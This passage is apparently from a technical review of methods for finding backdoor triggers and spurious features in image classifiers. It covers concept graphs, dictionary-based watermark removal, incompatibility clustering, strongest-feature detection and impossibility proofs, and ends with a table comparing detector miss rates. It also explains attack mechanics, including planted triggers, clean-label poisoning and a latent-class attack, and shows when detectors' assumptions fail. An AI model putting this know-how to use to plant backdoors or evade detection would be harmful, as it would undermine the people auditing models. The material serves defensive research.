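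Kowal and colleagues also used the graphs to explain why a ResNet-50 had labelled a tricycle as a rickshaw. They compared segments of the picture with the concepts in the graphs of both classes. The wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but the folding hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts. An auditor could examine a stop sign with a sticker on it in the same way.

The researchers tested the concepts by weakening one at each of four layers during classification. Accuracy fell faster than when they weakened random directions, which suggests that the networks use the concepts. Concepts with stronger paths to a class also tended to produce higher scores for that class when they showed the network only the matching segments.

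The main experiments do not include a planted mark, and they give no miss rate or false positive rate for marks. At the last layer, the networks usually had about two concepts per class, one for the foreground and one for the background, so a small logo in a corner would probably merge with the background. The auditor would then have to look for it at earlier layers, where the segments are smaller.

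Another limit is the number of images. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag, a random set of 50 will contain about ten tagged pictures. But if only 1% of a class is poisoned, a set of 50 has a 60% chance of containing no poisoned images, in which case the graph is very unlikely to have a node for the trigger.

Building a four-layer graph takes 15 minutes on average on one graphics processor, and a graph of all layers takes 36 hours. Building one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about ten days with four layers and about four years with all layers.

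### Reading the edges from a transformer's weights

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) builds concept graphs for vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. An extra token collects information for the classification. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each token separately.

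The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the multilayer perceptrons. It has 6,144 features per layer, and training penalises it for activating many of them at once, so that each feature tends to represent one recognisable pattern. A feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector for each layer that it contributes to. The raw weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is

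w(s→t) = (Σ_l d_(s,l)) · e_t

where d_(s,l) is the decoder vector of s for layer l, e_t is the encoder vector of t, and the sum covers the layers between them. If the decoder vectors of s add up to (2, 1) and the encoder vector of t is (3, −1), the raw weight is 5. This calculation needs no images.

However, two features can have a large raw weight even if they are almost never active in the same image. The final edge weight therefore takes into account how often they occur together:

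ŵ(s→t) = P(s and t are both active) · w(s→t)

If both features in the example are active 10% of the time, the final weight is 0.5.

Chen, Li and Peng tested these weights on 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, they took the ten concepts with the highest weights and replaced their activations with average values. They repeated this with concepts chosen by raw weight alone, by co-activation alone, and at random. The table gives the resulting accuracy for three transformers: CLIP, trained to match images with captions; DINO, trained without labels; and a network trained on ImageNet labels.

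| Concepts removed | CLIP | DINO | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Random | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Highest raw weight | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Highest co-activation | 50% | 72% | 62% |
| Highest final weight | 22% | 62% | 44% |

The final weight identified the most important concepts in all three networks, although the effect on DINO was modest. The test shows that the top-ranked concepts matter. Before certifying a class, an auditor would also have to know that the lower-ranked concepts are harmless, which the test does not show.

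### A rule for flagging spurious features

Chen, Li and Peng use the graph to flag spurious features automatically. For each class, they find the target concept, the one with the greatest influence on the class score. For every concept that leads to it, they record the edge weight and the share of the class's images in which both concepts are active. They take the images from ImageNet, LVIS and Visual Genome to avoid the bias of a single dataset.

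A concept with high weight and low co-activation counts as spurious, because the network relies on it although it is usually absent. A concept with high values for both counts as causal. A concept with low weight and high co-activation is "non-discriminative", meaning it is common in the class but the network does not use it.

The researchers don't give numerical cut-offs. The table applies the rule to invented values for the class "freight car", with cut-offs of 1 for edge weight and 30% for co-activation. For simplicity, it uses the same images for both.

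| Concept | Raw weight | Active with target concept | Edge weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagon body | 4 | 80% | 3.2 | Causal |
| Sky | 0.5 | 70% | 0.35 | Non-discriminative |
| Graffiti | 12 | 15% | 1.8 | Spurious |
| Website logo | 5 | 90% | 4.5 | Causal |

Multiplying by co-activation makes rare concepts harder to flag. Graffiti needs a raw weight above 6.7 to pass the cut-off, compared with 1.25 for the wagon body.

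In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the rule flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Earlier researchers had found both features by other means, so these are plausible successes. But Chen, Li and Peng present results for only these two classes. They report no miss rate or false positive rate, and they did not test the rule on planted marks.

Some false alarms seem likely. For example, a raised ladder is good evidence of a fire engine, but few pictures of fire engines show one, so the rule could flag it as spurious. The researchers acknowledge that a person also has to interpret the flagged concepts.

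### A watermark in most images of its class

The rule classifies the website logo in the table as causal, although an auditor would want to find such a mark. The rule treats frequent co-occurrence with a class as a sign that a feature belongs to it, and an accidental logo also co-occurs with its class.

The rule can still work if the auditor measures co-activation on images from other sources. Suppose that the logo appears in 90% of the suspect images and in none of the others. If suspect images make up a third of the pool, co-activation falls to 30%, the cut-off in the example. If the auditor leaves them out, it falls to about zero and the rule flags the logo. Using outside images fits the researchers' definition, which refers to features that rarely occur with the class in unbiased data. But the auditor then needs trustworthy images of every class, much like the clean reference sets that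 SCR and Beatrix require.

A planted trigger may be easier to catch than a common watermark. If it appears in 10% of the class's images, co-activation is low even in the suspect data, but the network may have learned a very strong response to it, as Qi and colleagues argue. A raw weight of 20 would give a final weight of 2, enough to flag the trigger in the example.

This assumes that the trigger also activates the target concept. A network might instead learn a route from the trigger to the class that bypasses the concept "freight car". The trigger and the concept would then never be active together, so the edge weight would be zero and the rule would miss the trigger.

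The method also describes attention only indirectly. In a transformer, information from a mark in the corner of an image can reach the classification token only through attention, so the graph may represent this part of the path poorly.

Chen, Li and Peng also removed a spurious feature from a classifier. They used Waterbirds, a dataset in which landbirds mostly appear on land and waterbirds on water. They built separate graphs for images with land and water backgrounds, kept the concepts that both graphs shared, and neutralised the rest. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The experiment shows that concepts in the graph can help repair a classifier, but the researchers already knew that the background was the problem.

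### Comparing the dataset with the model

BAGEL (Bias Analysis with a Graph for global Explanation Layers) compares what is in the images with what the network has learned. Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, begin with a list of named concepts, such as "snow" or "pointed ears". Some datasets come with annotations for these concepts. For the others, CLIP decides whether each image shows a concept. The first quantity is the share of images in class y that contain concept c:

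p_dataset(c | y) = N_(y,c) / N_y

The researchers then train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the concept from the network's features at one layer. Its average predicted probability over the images of the class is the second quantity, p_model(c | y). A concept and a class get an edge if either quantity reaches a threshold, normally 0.5. The colour of the edge shows which one did:

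| Edge | Share in dataset | Probability in model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | At least 0.5 | At least 0.5 |
| Blue | At least 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| Red | Below 0.5 | At least 0.5 |

For example, if 70 of 100 husky pictures show snow and the average probability at a layer is 0.62, the edge from "husky" to "snow" is green. The graph for a DenseNet-121 trained to distinguish huskies from wolves had red edges for "forest", "mountain" and "wood". Chorna and colleagues suggest that the network had come to rely too much on the background.

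The default threshold would hide many marks. The source tag on the horses has a share of only 0.2, so it would get an edge only if the model's probability reached 0.5. The auditor can lower the threshold, but that also adds edges for harmless concepts.

As Chorna and colleagues acknowledge, a green edge also doesn't show that the classifier uses the concept. The logistic regression shows only that the features contain information about the concept, and the network may not use that information when it assigns a class.

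For each dataset, the researchers took the five concepts most biased towards one class and measured what share their method recovered, averaging the best layer's result over eight networks. They compared the dataset with the model using either an F1 score, which requires a threshold, or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions without one. On huskies and wolves, the F1 score recovered 88% of the biased concepts and the divergence recovered 55%. On two species of fox, the divergence recovered all of them, while the F1 score recovered 50% according to the paper's summary and 60% according to its detailed results. An auditor with a new dataset would not know which measure to trust. The researchers give no false positive rate for either.

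One of their datasets is deliberately biased so that all the dogs are white and all the cats are black. This bias is similar to a planted mark, but the dataset's 80% hit rate doesn't show whether the graph revealed the colours. The published concept list includes "whiskered", "floppy-eared" and "snout" but no colours. The lists may be incomplete, because "forest" appears in the graph for huskies and wolves but not in their list. In any case, a graph built from a list can't contain a mark that nobody listed.

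*Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (2024) describes a similarly restricted method, which looks for biases in how objects occur together in a dataset and leaves other kinds of bias to future work. People do not normally annotate watermarks as objects in photographs, so the method would probably miss them. Its search for combinations of concepts also grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

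*ConceptScope* (2025) compares related tools, which look for known biases, by the precision of their ten highest-ranked results. Of two earlier methods, DOMINO reached 90% on Waterbirds but only 24% on NICO++, a dataset with several levels of bias, while ViG-Bias reached 100% on Waterbirds and between 60% and 67% on NICO++. Easy benchmarks can therefore overstate how well a method works. The figures also don't measure how many biased images a method missed outside its top ten.

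### Separate directions for writing and reading

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) argues that each concept needs two directions in feature space, whereas many methods use only one. The network writes the concept into its features along the encoding direction s, and the decoding direction w is needed to read it out.

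In a simple case, the features of an image patch are

x = αs + βd

where α is the strength of the concept, d is a direction for something unrelated, such as brightness, and β is the strength of that. To read the concept correctly, w must be at right angles to d and satisfy w · s = 1. Let s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1), which makes w = (1, −1). A patch with a watermark of strength 3 and brightness of strength 2 has the features (5, 2). Multiplying them by w gives 3, the correct strength, while multiplying them by s gives 5, because the brightness gets mixed in.

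The difference also matters for the edges of a graph. To find out how the watermark affects the classifier, an auditor should add more of s. Adding w would also change the brightness, which could cause some of the effect. Kowal and colleagues use the direction from a linear classifier that detects a concept, so their edge weights may also include effects from things other than the concept.

Doumanoglou and colleagues learn the pairs without labels. They cluster patches by the direction of their features, in such a way that each patch belongs to only a few clusters, and this provides the decoding directions. They estimate each encoding direction from the covariance between the features and the decoded strength z = w · x:

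ŝ = cov(x, z) / var(z)

Another training term uses the network's own weights to favor concepts whose presence is uncertain where the network's answer is also uncertain, which makes the concepts more likely to affect the output. The researchers then shift the features along ŝ and record how the probability of each class changes. This gives a sensitivity between −1 and 1 for every pair of concept and class. An auditor could use these sensitivities as the edges of a graph.

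Doumanoglou and colleagues checked whether the two directions of a pair belong together by altering images to strengthen the decoded concept and observing how the features moved. In about 90% of cases, the cosine between this movement and the encoding direction was above 0.7.

They also measured how well the decoding directions find ordinary concepts, such as skyscrapers, in labelled images. For a ResNet-18 with 448 pairs, the average precision was 83% but the average true positive rate was only 22%. An auditor could usually trust the patches that the detector flags, but it would miss nearly four in five patches that contain the concept. That may be enough to reveal a pattern, but not to remove every image that contains it. These figures don't apply directly to watermarks, which vary less from image to image than skyscrapers do.

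The labels come from Broden, a dataset annotated for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A direction that responded to a watermark might therefore get a misleading name or none at all, and the auditor would have to look at the images it responds to. The researchers also used their directions to correct a classifier's flawed behaviour, but in what they call a toy setting.

### Three watermarks on the digit 6

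Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, tested their method, DictXAI, on planted marks. It defines concepts in the pixels instead of the internal features, so the same concepts apply to any network. The concepts form a dictionary of small patterns, such as strokes. For each image x, the method looks for a few patterns d_j that add up to nearly the same image, by minimising

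½ ‖Σ_j α_j d_j − x‖² + λ Σ_j |α_j|

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second drives most of the weights α_j to zero, so each image uses only a few patterns. The method keeps whatever the patterns don't reproduce as an extra residual pattern, so the classifier still receives exactly the original image.

The method then distributes the classifier's score among the patterns. In the version based on layer-wise relevance propagation, each pattern receives a share of the relevance of every pixel:

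R_j = Σ_i (α_j d_(j,i) / x_i) · R_i

where d_(j,i) is the value of pattern j at pixel i. If a stripe accounts for 0.8 of a pixel's value of 1 and a pen stroke for 0.2, and the pixel has a relevance of 5, the stripe receives 4 and the stroke 1. The result is a simple graph in which every pattern has one edge to the class.

The researchers used 5,000 MNIST images, 90% of them for training. In each of three versions of the data, they stamped one type of watermark on every training image of a 6: a horizontal stripe in a fixed place, a dotted line in varying places, or a small signature in the bottom-right corner. They trained five networks on each version. Comparing images within the class would not have exposed the watermark, because all the sixes carried it. Activation Clustering, for example, would have had no unmarked sixes to separate from the marked ones.

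They also learned a dictionary of 400 patterns from each marked dataset. They ranked the patterns by how much of their relevance fell on the watermark, removed the highest-ranked ones from the images and retrained the network. For the final test, they put the watermark on 20% of the images regardless of digit, so a network that still relied on the watermark would make mistakes.

| Watermark | Patterns removed at best accuracy | Accuracy below clean training |
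|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stripe | 2.8% (about 11) | 0.7 points |
| Dotted line | 5.8% (about 23) | 0.0 points |
| Signature | 1.0% (4) | 0.2 points |

A few patterns were enough to represent each mark, and removing them left the digits mostly intact. Removing the most relevant individual pixels in the marked area also helped, but the best result required removing between 5.7% and 9.6% of all pixels. Methods based on standard mathematical patterns, such as waves, did not improve on the original network for the stripe or the dotted line.

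But the researchers told every method where the watermark was. The ranking used a mask of the marked pixels, as a stand-in for a human inspector who had already recognised the mark. The experiment tests removal and not discovery, and Schnake and colleagues report no miss rate or false positive rate. They also used accuracy on the final test images to identify the best number of patterns. An auditor who didn't know the mark would not have such a test set, and would need another way to decide when to stop.

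The paper also describes the retraining inconsistently. The main text describes training new networks from scratch, whereas the supplement describes further training of the original networks on cleaned test images. If those are the same digits used in the final test, the accuracies are probably too high.

An auditor without a mask could look at the patterns most relevant to "6". A straight stripe might stand out among the digit's curved strokes, and would be easier to recognise than a list of internal features. This would work best for marks common enough to get their own patterns in the dictionary. The watermark here was in about a tenth of all training images, but a trigger in 0.1% of images might have no pattern of its own and end up in the residual, where unusually high relevance would be the only clue.

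The method may also be hard to apply to photographs. MNIST images have only 784 pixels, and Schnake and colleagues warn that the number of patterns needed can grow exponentially with the size of the input.

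## The view that no detector works without an assumption about the trigger

Suppose an auditor receives 5,000 pictures labelled "cat", and the cats in 250 of them wear hats. An attacker may have edited the hats into ordinary pictures to plant a backdoor, or the supplier may have collected pictures from a costume contest and labelled them honestly. If the editing is good enough, both histories can produce exactly the same files.

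Training on the same files in the same way produces the same network, with the same internal features, relevance maps and concept graphs. A detector therefore flags the hats with the same probability, q, whether or not there was an attack. It misses the attack with probability 1 − q and raises a false alarm with probability q, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet cats, and they also argue from this example that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. The hats were only somewhat realistic, and a close look might have exposed the editing, but the researchers expect that careful editing or an image generator could hide it.

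Under this argument, a detector can still work, but only as long as its assumptions hold. Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE draw on robust statistics, which gets its guarantees by assuming that clean data has a certain form, such as a roughly normal distribution. Khaddaj and colleagues note that hardly any such description exists for photographs. A detector for images therefore has to rest on some other assumption.

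### What the detectors assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by assumption. The table lists the main ones, together with the images that would violate them.

| Assumption | Poison that escapes | Clean images at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean images separate in feature space | Poison whose features resemble those of the target class | A natural subgroup with distinctive features |
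| The trigger is small or has a known form | A large, realistic trigger, such as a hat | Images with a small natural feature that sways the network |
| Poisoned images don't help the network classify clean ones | Poison that also teaches the network about the genuine class | A subgroup unlike the rest of its class |
| The trigger is the strongest feature in the data | A trigger weaker than some natural feature | A rare subgroup whose images strongly support one another |

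Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE belong in the first row. SCAn and SCR describe natural variation more carefully, but they still work only if the poison shifts the features in a way that this variation does not explain.

Other defences instead assume that every important feature of the clean data appears in many images. They train separate networks on separate parts of the dataset and take a vote, so a few poisoned images can influence only a few votes. This can guarantee a prediction without detecting the poisoned images, but real datasets contain useful features that appear in only a few images. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) reports that the best method of this kind could certify only 16% of CIFAR-10 against 50 poisoned images.

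### Incompatibility clustering

Jin and colleagues base their method on the third row of the table. Training on a stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" does not help a network recognise genuine speed-limit signs, and it may make the network worse at recognising stop signs.

To make this precise, they consider two sets of images, S and T. They train a network on a random fraction of both sets combined, for example half of each class, and measure its error on S. The average of this error over many random draws is ε(S | T), or ε(S) if T is empty. T is incompatible with S if

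ε(S) ≤ ε(S | T)

For example, if a network misclassifies 10% of the clean images when the pool contains no poison and 12% when it does, the poison is incompatible with the clean images.

Suppose that a dataset consists of two groups, and that every part of one is incompatible with every part of the other. Jin and colleagues prove that the smallest subset with the lowest possible ε(S) comes entirely from one group, because removing the incompatible images from a mixed subset never raises the error on the rest. An auditor could find this subset, set it aside and repeat the search on the remaining images until the whole dataset was divided into subsets that were each entirely clean or entirely poisoned.

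Nobody can test every subset of 50,000 images, so the method approximates the search with an algorithm called Inverse Self-Paced Learning:

1. Train a network on a random sample of the current set, which at first is the whole dataset.
2. Measure the network's loss (its training error) on every image in the dataset.
3. Keep the images with the lowest losses as the new current set.
4. Repeat these steps, keeping a smaller share each time, until the set reaches a chosen size.

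The auditor then trains one network on each of the resulting sets. Each network votes for every set in which it classifies more than half of the images correctly, and its vote is weighted by the number of images it was trained on. The auditor treats sets that receive more than half of the total vote as clean, which works only if most of the data is clean.

Jin and colleagues tried the method in 165 attack scenarios on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. It reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 1% in 134 of them. It succeeded in 50 of 55 scenarios at the lowest level of poisoning and 36 of 55 at the highest. The hardest triggers on CIFAR-10 were small pictures, such as a copyright sign or a peace sign, stamped on mislabelled images. The method succeeded against these in 12 of 24 scenarios, compared with 22 of 24 on the traffic signs.

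They also checked the assumption directly. Adding poison lowered overall accuracy on clean images in all the CIFAR-10 datasets they tested. In a clean-label attack, however, the loss came from the other classes, and accuracy on clean images of the poisoned class rose because the network still learned something about that class from the poisoned images.

An ordinary watermark may violate the assumption more seriously. If a logo covers one corner of a horse picture, the network still learns about horses from the rest of the picture, so the method is unlikely to separate it from other horse pictures.

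### The strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose the assumption in the last row of the table. They argue that it is tied to the attack's success, because a backdoor works only if the trigger strongly affects the network. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no basis for singling out the planted one.

They define a feature as a yes-or-no property of an image, such as containing a red square. Its strength is the effect that one more training image with the feature has on the network's answers for other images with it. They measure the answer by its margin, which is the score of the labelled class minus the highest score of any other class. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with the feature when the training set contains exactly k other images with it. The strength is

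s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If the average margin rises from 2.00 with 100 red squares to 2.05 with 101, the strength at 100 is 0.05.

To illustrate this, the researchers put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, relabelled those images as one class, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. Networks trained on more images with the square had higher margins on other images with the square, but their margins on clean images did not change.

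Formally, the assumption is that if p images carry the trigger and each random subset contains half of the data, then s(p/2) is at least δ higher for the trigger than for any other feature found in p images.

Khaddaj and colleagues support this with the mean value theorem. In a successful attack, the margin on images with the trigger is low when the training set contains no poisoned images and high when it contains all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. But the steep part need not be at p/2, and the theorem doesn't rule out an even stronger natural feature.

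### Searching for images that support one another

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't count the images that contain it. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore estimate how much every training image influences every other. They use a datamodel, which predicts the margin on an image z by adding up one weight for each image i in the training subset S′:

margin(z) ≈ Σ_(i in S′) w_(z,i)

The weights are fitted to the results of networks trained on many different subsets. For CIFAR-10, this gives a 50,000 by 50,000 table of influences.

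With this table, the auditor can estimate the strength of whatever feature a group G of images has in common, without knowing what the feature is. If the group contains p of the dataset's n images, the estimate is the average over all z in G of

(1/p) Σ_(i in G) w_(z,i) − (1/(n − p)) Σ_(i not in G) w_(z,i)

The first term is the average influence of the group's members on z, and the second is the average influence of outsiders. The formula subtracts the second because all subsets have the same size, so adding a member means removing an outsider. If members raise one another's margins by 0.05 on average and outsiders raise them by 0.001, the strength is 0.049.

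Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this estimate is off by at most C · √ε · n^(1/4), where ε is here the datamodel's mean squared error and C is a constant. If the trigger's lead δ is more than twice this limit, the poisoned images are the only group of size p with the highest estimate. (The printed condition is p times stricter, but the steps of the proof support this one.)

Finding that group is hard because the auditor doesn't know p and no fast exact method exists for problems of this type. Even a simplified version took a commercial solver several days. The researchers instead start with a random group and repeatedly swap one member for one outsider, always choosing the swap that raises the total most, until no swap raises it. They do this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120 images. An image gets 1/k points each time it ends up in a group of size k. They then remove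 the 10% of images with the most points.

### Results and a failed assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues tested their method in eight experiments on CIFAR-10 and compared it with earlier defences, including incompatibility clustering. The table shows how often the backdoor worked after each treatment.

| Attack | No defence | Strongest feature | Incompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label (four tests) | 50.5% to 99.2% | 0.8% to 2.3% | 0.6% to 0.8% |
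| Clean-label, images distorted first (two tests) | 15.7% and 58.6% | 0.9% and 0.8% | 0.7% and 0.7% |
| Clean-label, no distortion (two tests) | 26.1% and 50.6% | 3.6% and 3.4% | 9.9% and 26.1% |

Incompatibility clustering did worst on correctly labelled, undistorted pictures, which are also the ones the network is most likely to learn the genuine class from. In other cases, it was slightly more effective than the strongest-feature method and lowered accuracy on clean images by under one percentage point, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for that method.

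The strongest-feature assumption failed in one of eight experiments. In the other seven, the estimated strength of the trigger's effect on each image separated poisoned images from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.97. In the failed experiment, a dirty-label test with 5% of the data poisoned, the AUC was only 0.61. Half of the poisoned images were already enough to teach the network the trigger, so adding one more changed nothing and the estimated strength was about zero. Training on subsets with 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUC to 0.99.

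The researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. Without that knowledge, an auditor would not have known to change the subset size. The backdoor worked 96% of the time before treatment, so even a very successful attack can violate an assumption that was supposed to hold for successful attacks.

The search also introduces errors. Its scores separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC between 0.74 and 0.96. Removing the highest-scoring tenth of the images was enough to disable the backdoors, but when 1.5% of the dataset is poisoned, at least 85% of the images in that tenth are clean. Training 100,000 networks took about a day on 16 GPUs, even with very small images.

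Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, dispute the assumption that networks always learn triggers more easily than natural features. They tracked the training loss for seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that the network learned some poisoned images faster than clean ones and others more slowly. A network may learn a trigger late and still depend heavily on each example of it, so slow learning does not necessarily mean low strength. A more direct problem is that a dataset can contain several triggers, and only one can be the strongest. When Alex and colleagues planted all seven at once, the network learned every one with little loss of accuracy.

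Their own detector, BaDLoss, covers more attacks because it assumes only that the network learns poisoned images at an unusual pace. It compares each image's loss over 30 epochs with the losses of 250 images known to be clean, and removes the 40% of the dataset that differs most. With all seven triggers present, the backdoors' average success rate fell to 8.0%, compared with an average of 64.5% for the other defences tested. But only about 8% of the data was poisoned, so at least four in five of the removed images were clean.

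### Does it matter who planted the mark?

An auditor might reply that they should remove every spurious feature, because a hat that makes the network output "cat" will cause errors whether an attacker or a contest put it there. This is a good argument for removing a logo that got into the images by accident.

It is less convincing for natural subgroups. Khaddaj and colleagues' example of a strong feature is a rare breed of dog, because each additional picture quickly improves the network's accuracy on that breed. A search for images that strongly support one another could therefore find the breed in a clean dataset. Suppose that the breed makes up 1% of the dog pictures, and that accuracy on it falls from 90% to 40% when the auditor removes its pictures. Overall accuracy on dogs falls by only half a percentage point, so an ordinary test would barely show the damage.

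Some of the accuracy that Khaddaj and colleagues lost may have come from such subgroups, and some from training on fewer images. They did not test removing the same number of images at random, so their results can't separate the two effects.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) argue in *EX-RAY* that planted and natural triggers also call for different remedies. They show that, in a network trained on clean ImageNet data, a 25-by-25-pixel patch of a junco's eye and beak changes the answer for 78% of hummingbird pictures. A network has to respond to such details to distinguish two similar birds, so natural triggers are unavoidable. Liu and colleagues advise users to reject a model with a planted backdoor but to use one with natural triggers cautiously. An auditor has another reason to care whether a trigger was planted, since a supplier who planted one may have planted others.

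### What clean reference images can and cannot settle

The other reply is that a clean reference set supplies the missing information. EX-RAY partly supports this. It uses a few clean images of every class to check candidate triggers, but it inspects trained models and relies on another detector to find the candidates.

EX-RAY first looks for the smallest set of internal features that distinguishes two classes, meaning that swapping these features between images of the two classes also swaps the network's predictions. It then does the same for images of one class with and without the candidate trigger. If the two sets overlap substantially, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural. For example, a junco's beak helps distinguish juncos from hummingbirds, but a purple polygon does not.

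Liu and colleagues tested EX-RAY on thousands of models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by a United States intelligence research agency. It removed 78% to 100% of another detector's false positives but increased that detector's false negatives by up to 30%. Clean images are useful here, but the method also assumes that a planted trigger uses features that don't already distinguish the two classes. That assumption would fail if an attacker used a junco's beak as the trigger.

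Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that no number of clean images makes such assumptions unnecessary. They consider a detector that receives the training data together with a complete description of how clean images are distributed, which is more than any reference set could provide. The detector must decide whether the data contains poison, but it knows nothing about the attack. For some combination of clean data and attack, its error rate will exceed e unless the number of training images N satisfies, approximately,

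N ≥ √( b · |X| · ln(1/(2e)) )

Here |X| is the number of possible images, assumed to be very large. The permitted overlap between the clean and poisoned distributions is b, which ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (they may be identical). (*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) uses the same measure of distance between distributions to analyse how detectable a backdoor is.) With b at 0.001 and e at 10%, the detector would need more than 10^3697 CIFAR-10-sized images.

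Suppose clean pictures are random arrangements of pixels, all equally likely, and the attacker draws the poisoned ones from a secret thousandth of these arrangements. Every poisoned picture could then also be a clean one, so only repeated pictures could reveal the attack, and repeats are extremely rare.

Real photographs are very different from random pixels, so the theorem doesn't show that detection fails on CIFAR-10. Pichler and colleagues also show that detection can succeed under an assumption that limits the possible datasets and attacks. If the limits are strict enough that a program can learn from clean examples to recognise data from elsewhere, then a detector given enough clean images can get as close as desired to the performance of one that knows the attack.

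Reference images of cats from another supplier would probably show few hats under either history. The auditor could learn from them that hats are unusual, but not how the hats got into the training data.

### An undeclared class with no trigger

In the attacks described so far, the attacker adds a pattern to an image. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes an attack that needs no pattern. The attacker labels unaltered pictures of a class outside the declared list as one of the declared classes, and the network learns to treat the undeclared class as part of the declared one. For example, an access-control system trained on these pictures could admit people it should refuse.

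Yang, Miller and Kesidis tried this with every pair of CIFAR-10 classes, leaving one class off the list and labelling its pictures as the other (the target class). The networks assigned new pictures of the undeclared class to the target class 93.4% of the time. Their accuracy on the declared classes was 93.0%, against 93.5% for clean networks.

Relabelling the whole undeclared class made it half of the target class, which is enough to break any rule that treats the smaller cluster as poison. The strongest-feature method might also fail, because with so many examples, one more picture may add almost nothing.

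An inspector would notice ships in a folder of cats. Vans in a folder of cars are harder to judge, because the supplier may have meant "car" to include vans. The same pictures and labels could come from an attack or from a broader definition, and an inspector can't tell which from the images. Yang, Miller and Kesidis point out that a cluster within a class doesn't prove that somebody mislabelled it. A clean reference set won't contain the undeclared class, because nobody knew to include it.

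Their detector makes use of that absence. It needs only the trained network and 30 clean images of each declared class, and it searches for an artificial image z that minimises

C(z) + λH(z)

C(z) is the average alignment between the network's features for z and the typical features of each declared class. H(z) measures the uncertainty of the network's prediction, and λ sets the weight of H(z) in the total. A low total means the network confidently assigns z to a declared class although z shares few features with any of them. The search starts from 64 random points, and the detector flags the network if the lowest C(z) among the confident results is below a threshold.

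The detector's AUC was 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on ten classes from Tiny ImageNet, while two detectors designed for triggers scored between 0.36 and 0.60. The artificial images also gave some idea of what was hidden, such as cross shapes for aeroplanes and triangular sails for ships.

This method also makes an assumption, namely that a clean network never gives a confident answer for features outside the declared classes. A legitimate subgroup missing from the 30 reference images could violate it. The tests included only ten clean networks per dataset and no deliberately incomplete reference sets, so they don't show how often a missing subgroup would cause a false alarm.

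## How many poisoned images the detectors miss

A detector finds poisoned images only where its assumptions hold, so its miss rate depends heavily on which attacks researchers test it on. Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors in 30 tests, with twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They ran every test ten times and averaged the results. Most attacks poisoned 1% or 5% of the training images, and the lowest rate was 0.1%. The triggers ranged from small patches and faint overlaid pictures to a slight warping of the whole image.

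The comparison includes four detectors besides SCAn, SPECTRE, Beatrix and FLARE. SAM-Beatrix is a version of Beatrix that changes the training to strengthen backdoor-related activations. Confusion Training, from *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), trains the network on clean images with constantly changing false labels, until it can hardly fit the clean images in the dataset but still fits the poisoned ones. *PSBD* (2024) proposes switching on dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, and judging images by how their predicted class changes. AGPD, introduced by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), calculates the direction in feature space that would raise each image's class score fastest and looks for classes in which these directions vary unusually widely.

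The table gives the true positive rates in per cent. The last column gives the number of tests in which a detector found fewer than 80% of the poisoned images, which Yang and colleagues treat as a failure.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, average | Tiny ImageNet, average | Patch on CIFAR-10, 1% poisoned | Patch on CIFAR-100, 5% poisoned | Failures in 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
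| SCR | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 99.4 | 0 |
| SPECTRE | 86.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 94.8 | 82.8 | 11 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2 | 68.8 | 77.8 | 96.6 | 43.8 | 14 |
| Beatrix | 81.2 | 37.4 | 53.7 | 62.4 | 26.5 | 16 |
| Confusion Training | 80.3 | 62.0 | 87.0 | 95.2 | 77.8 | 7 |
| PSBD | 74.1 | 54.8 | 53.0 | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| AGPD | 71.2 | 43.3 | 63.9 | 70.8 | 1.5 | 12 |
| FLARE | 41.3 | 52.7 | 33.3 | 7.0 | 88.1 | 17 |
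| SCAn | 40.0 | 65.9 | 65.7 | 0 | 95.6 | 13 |

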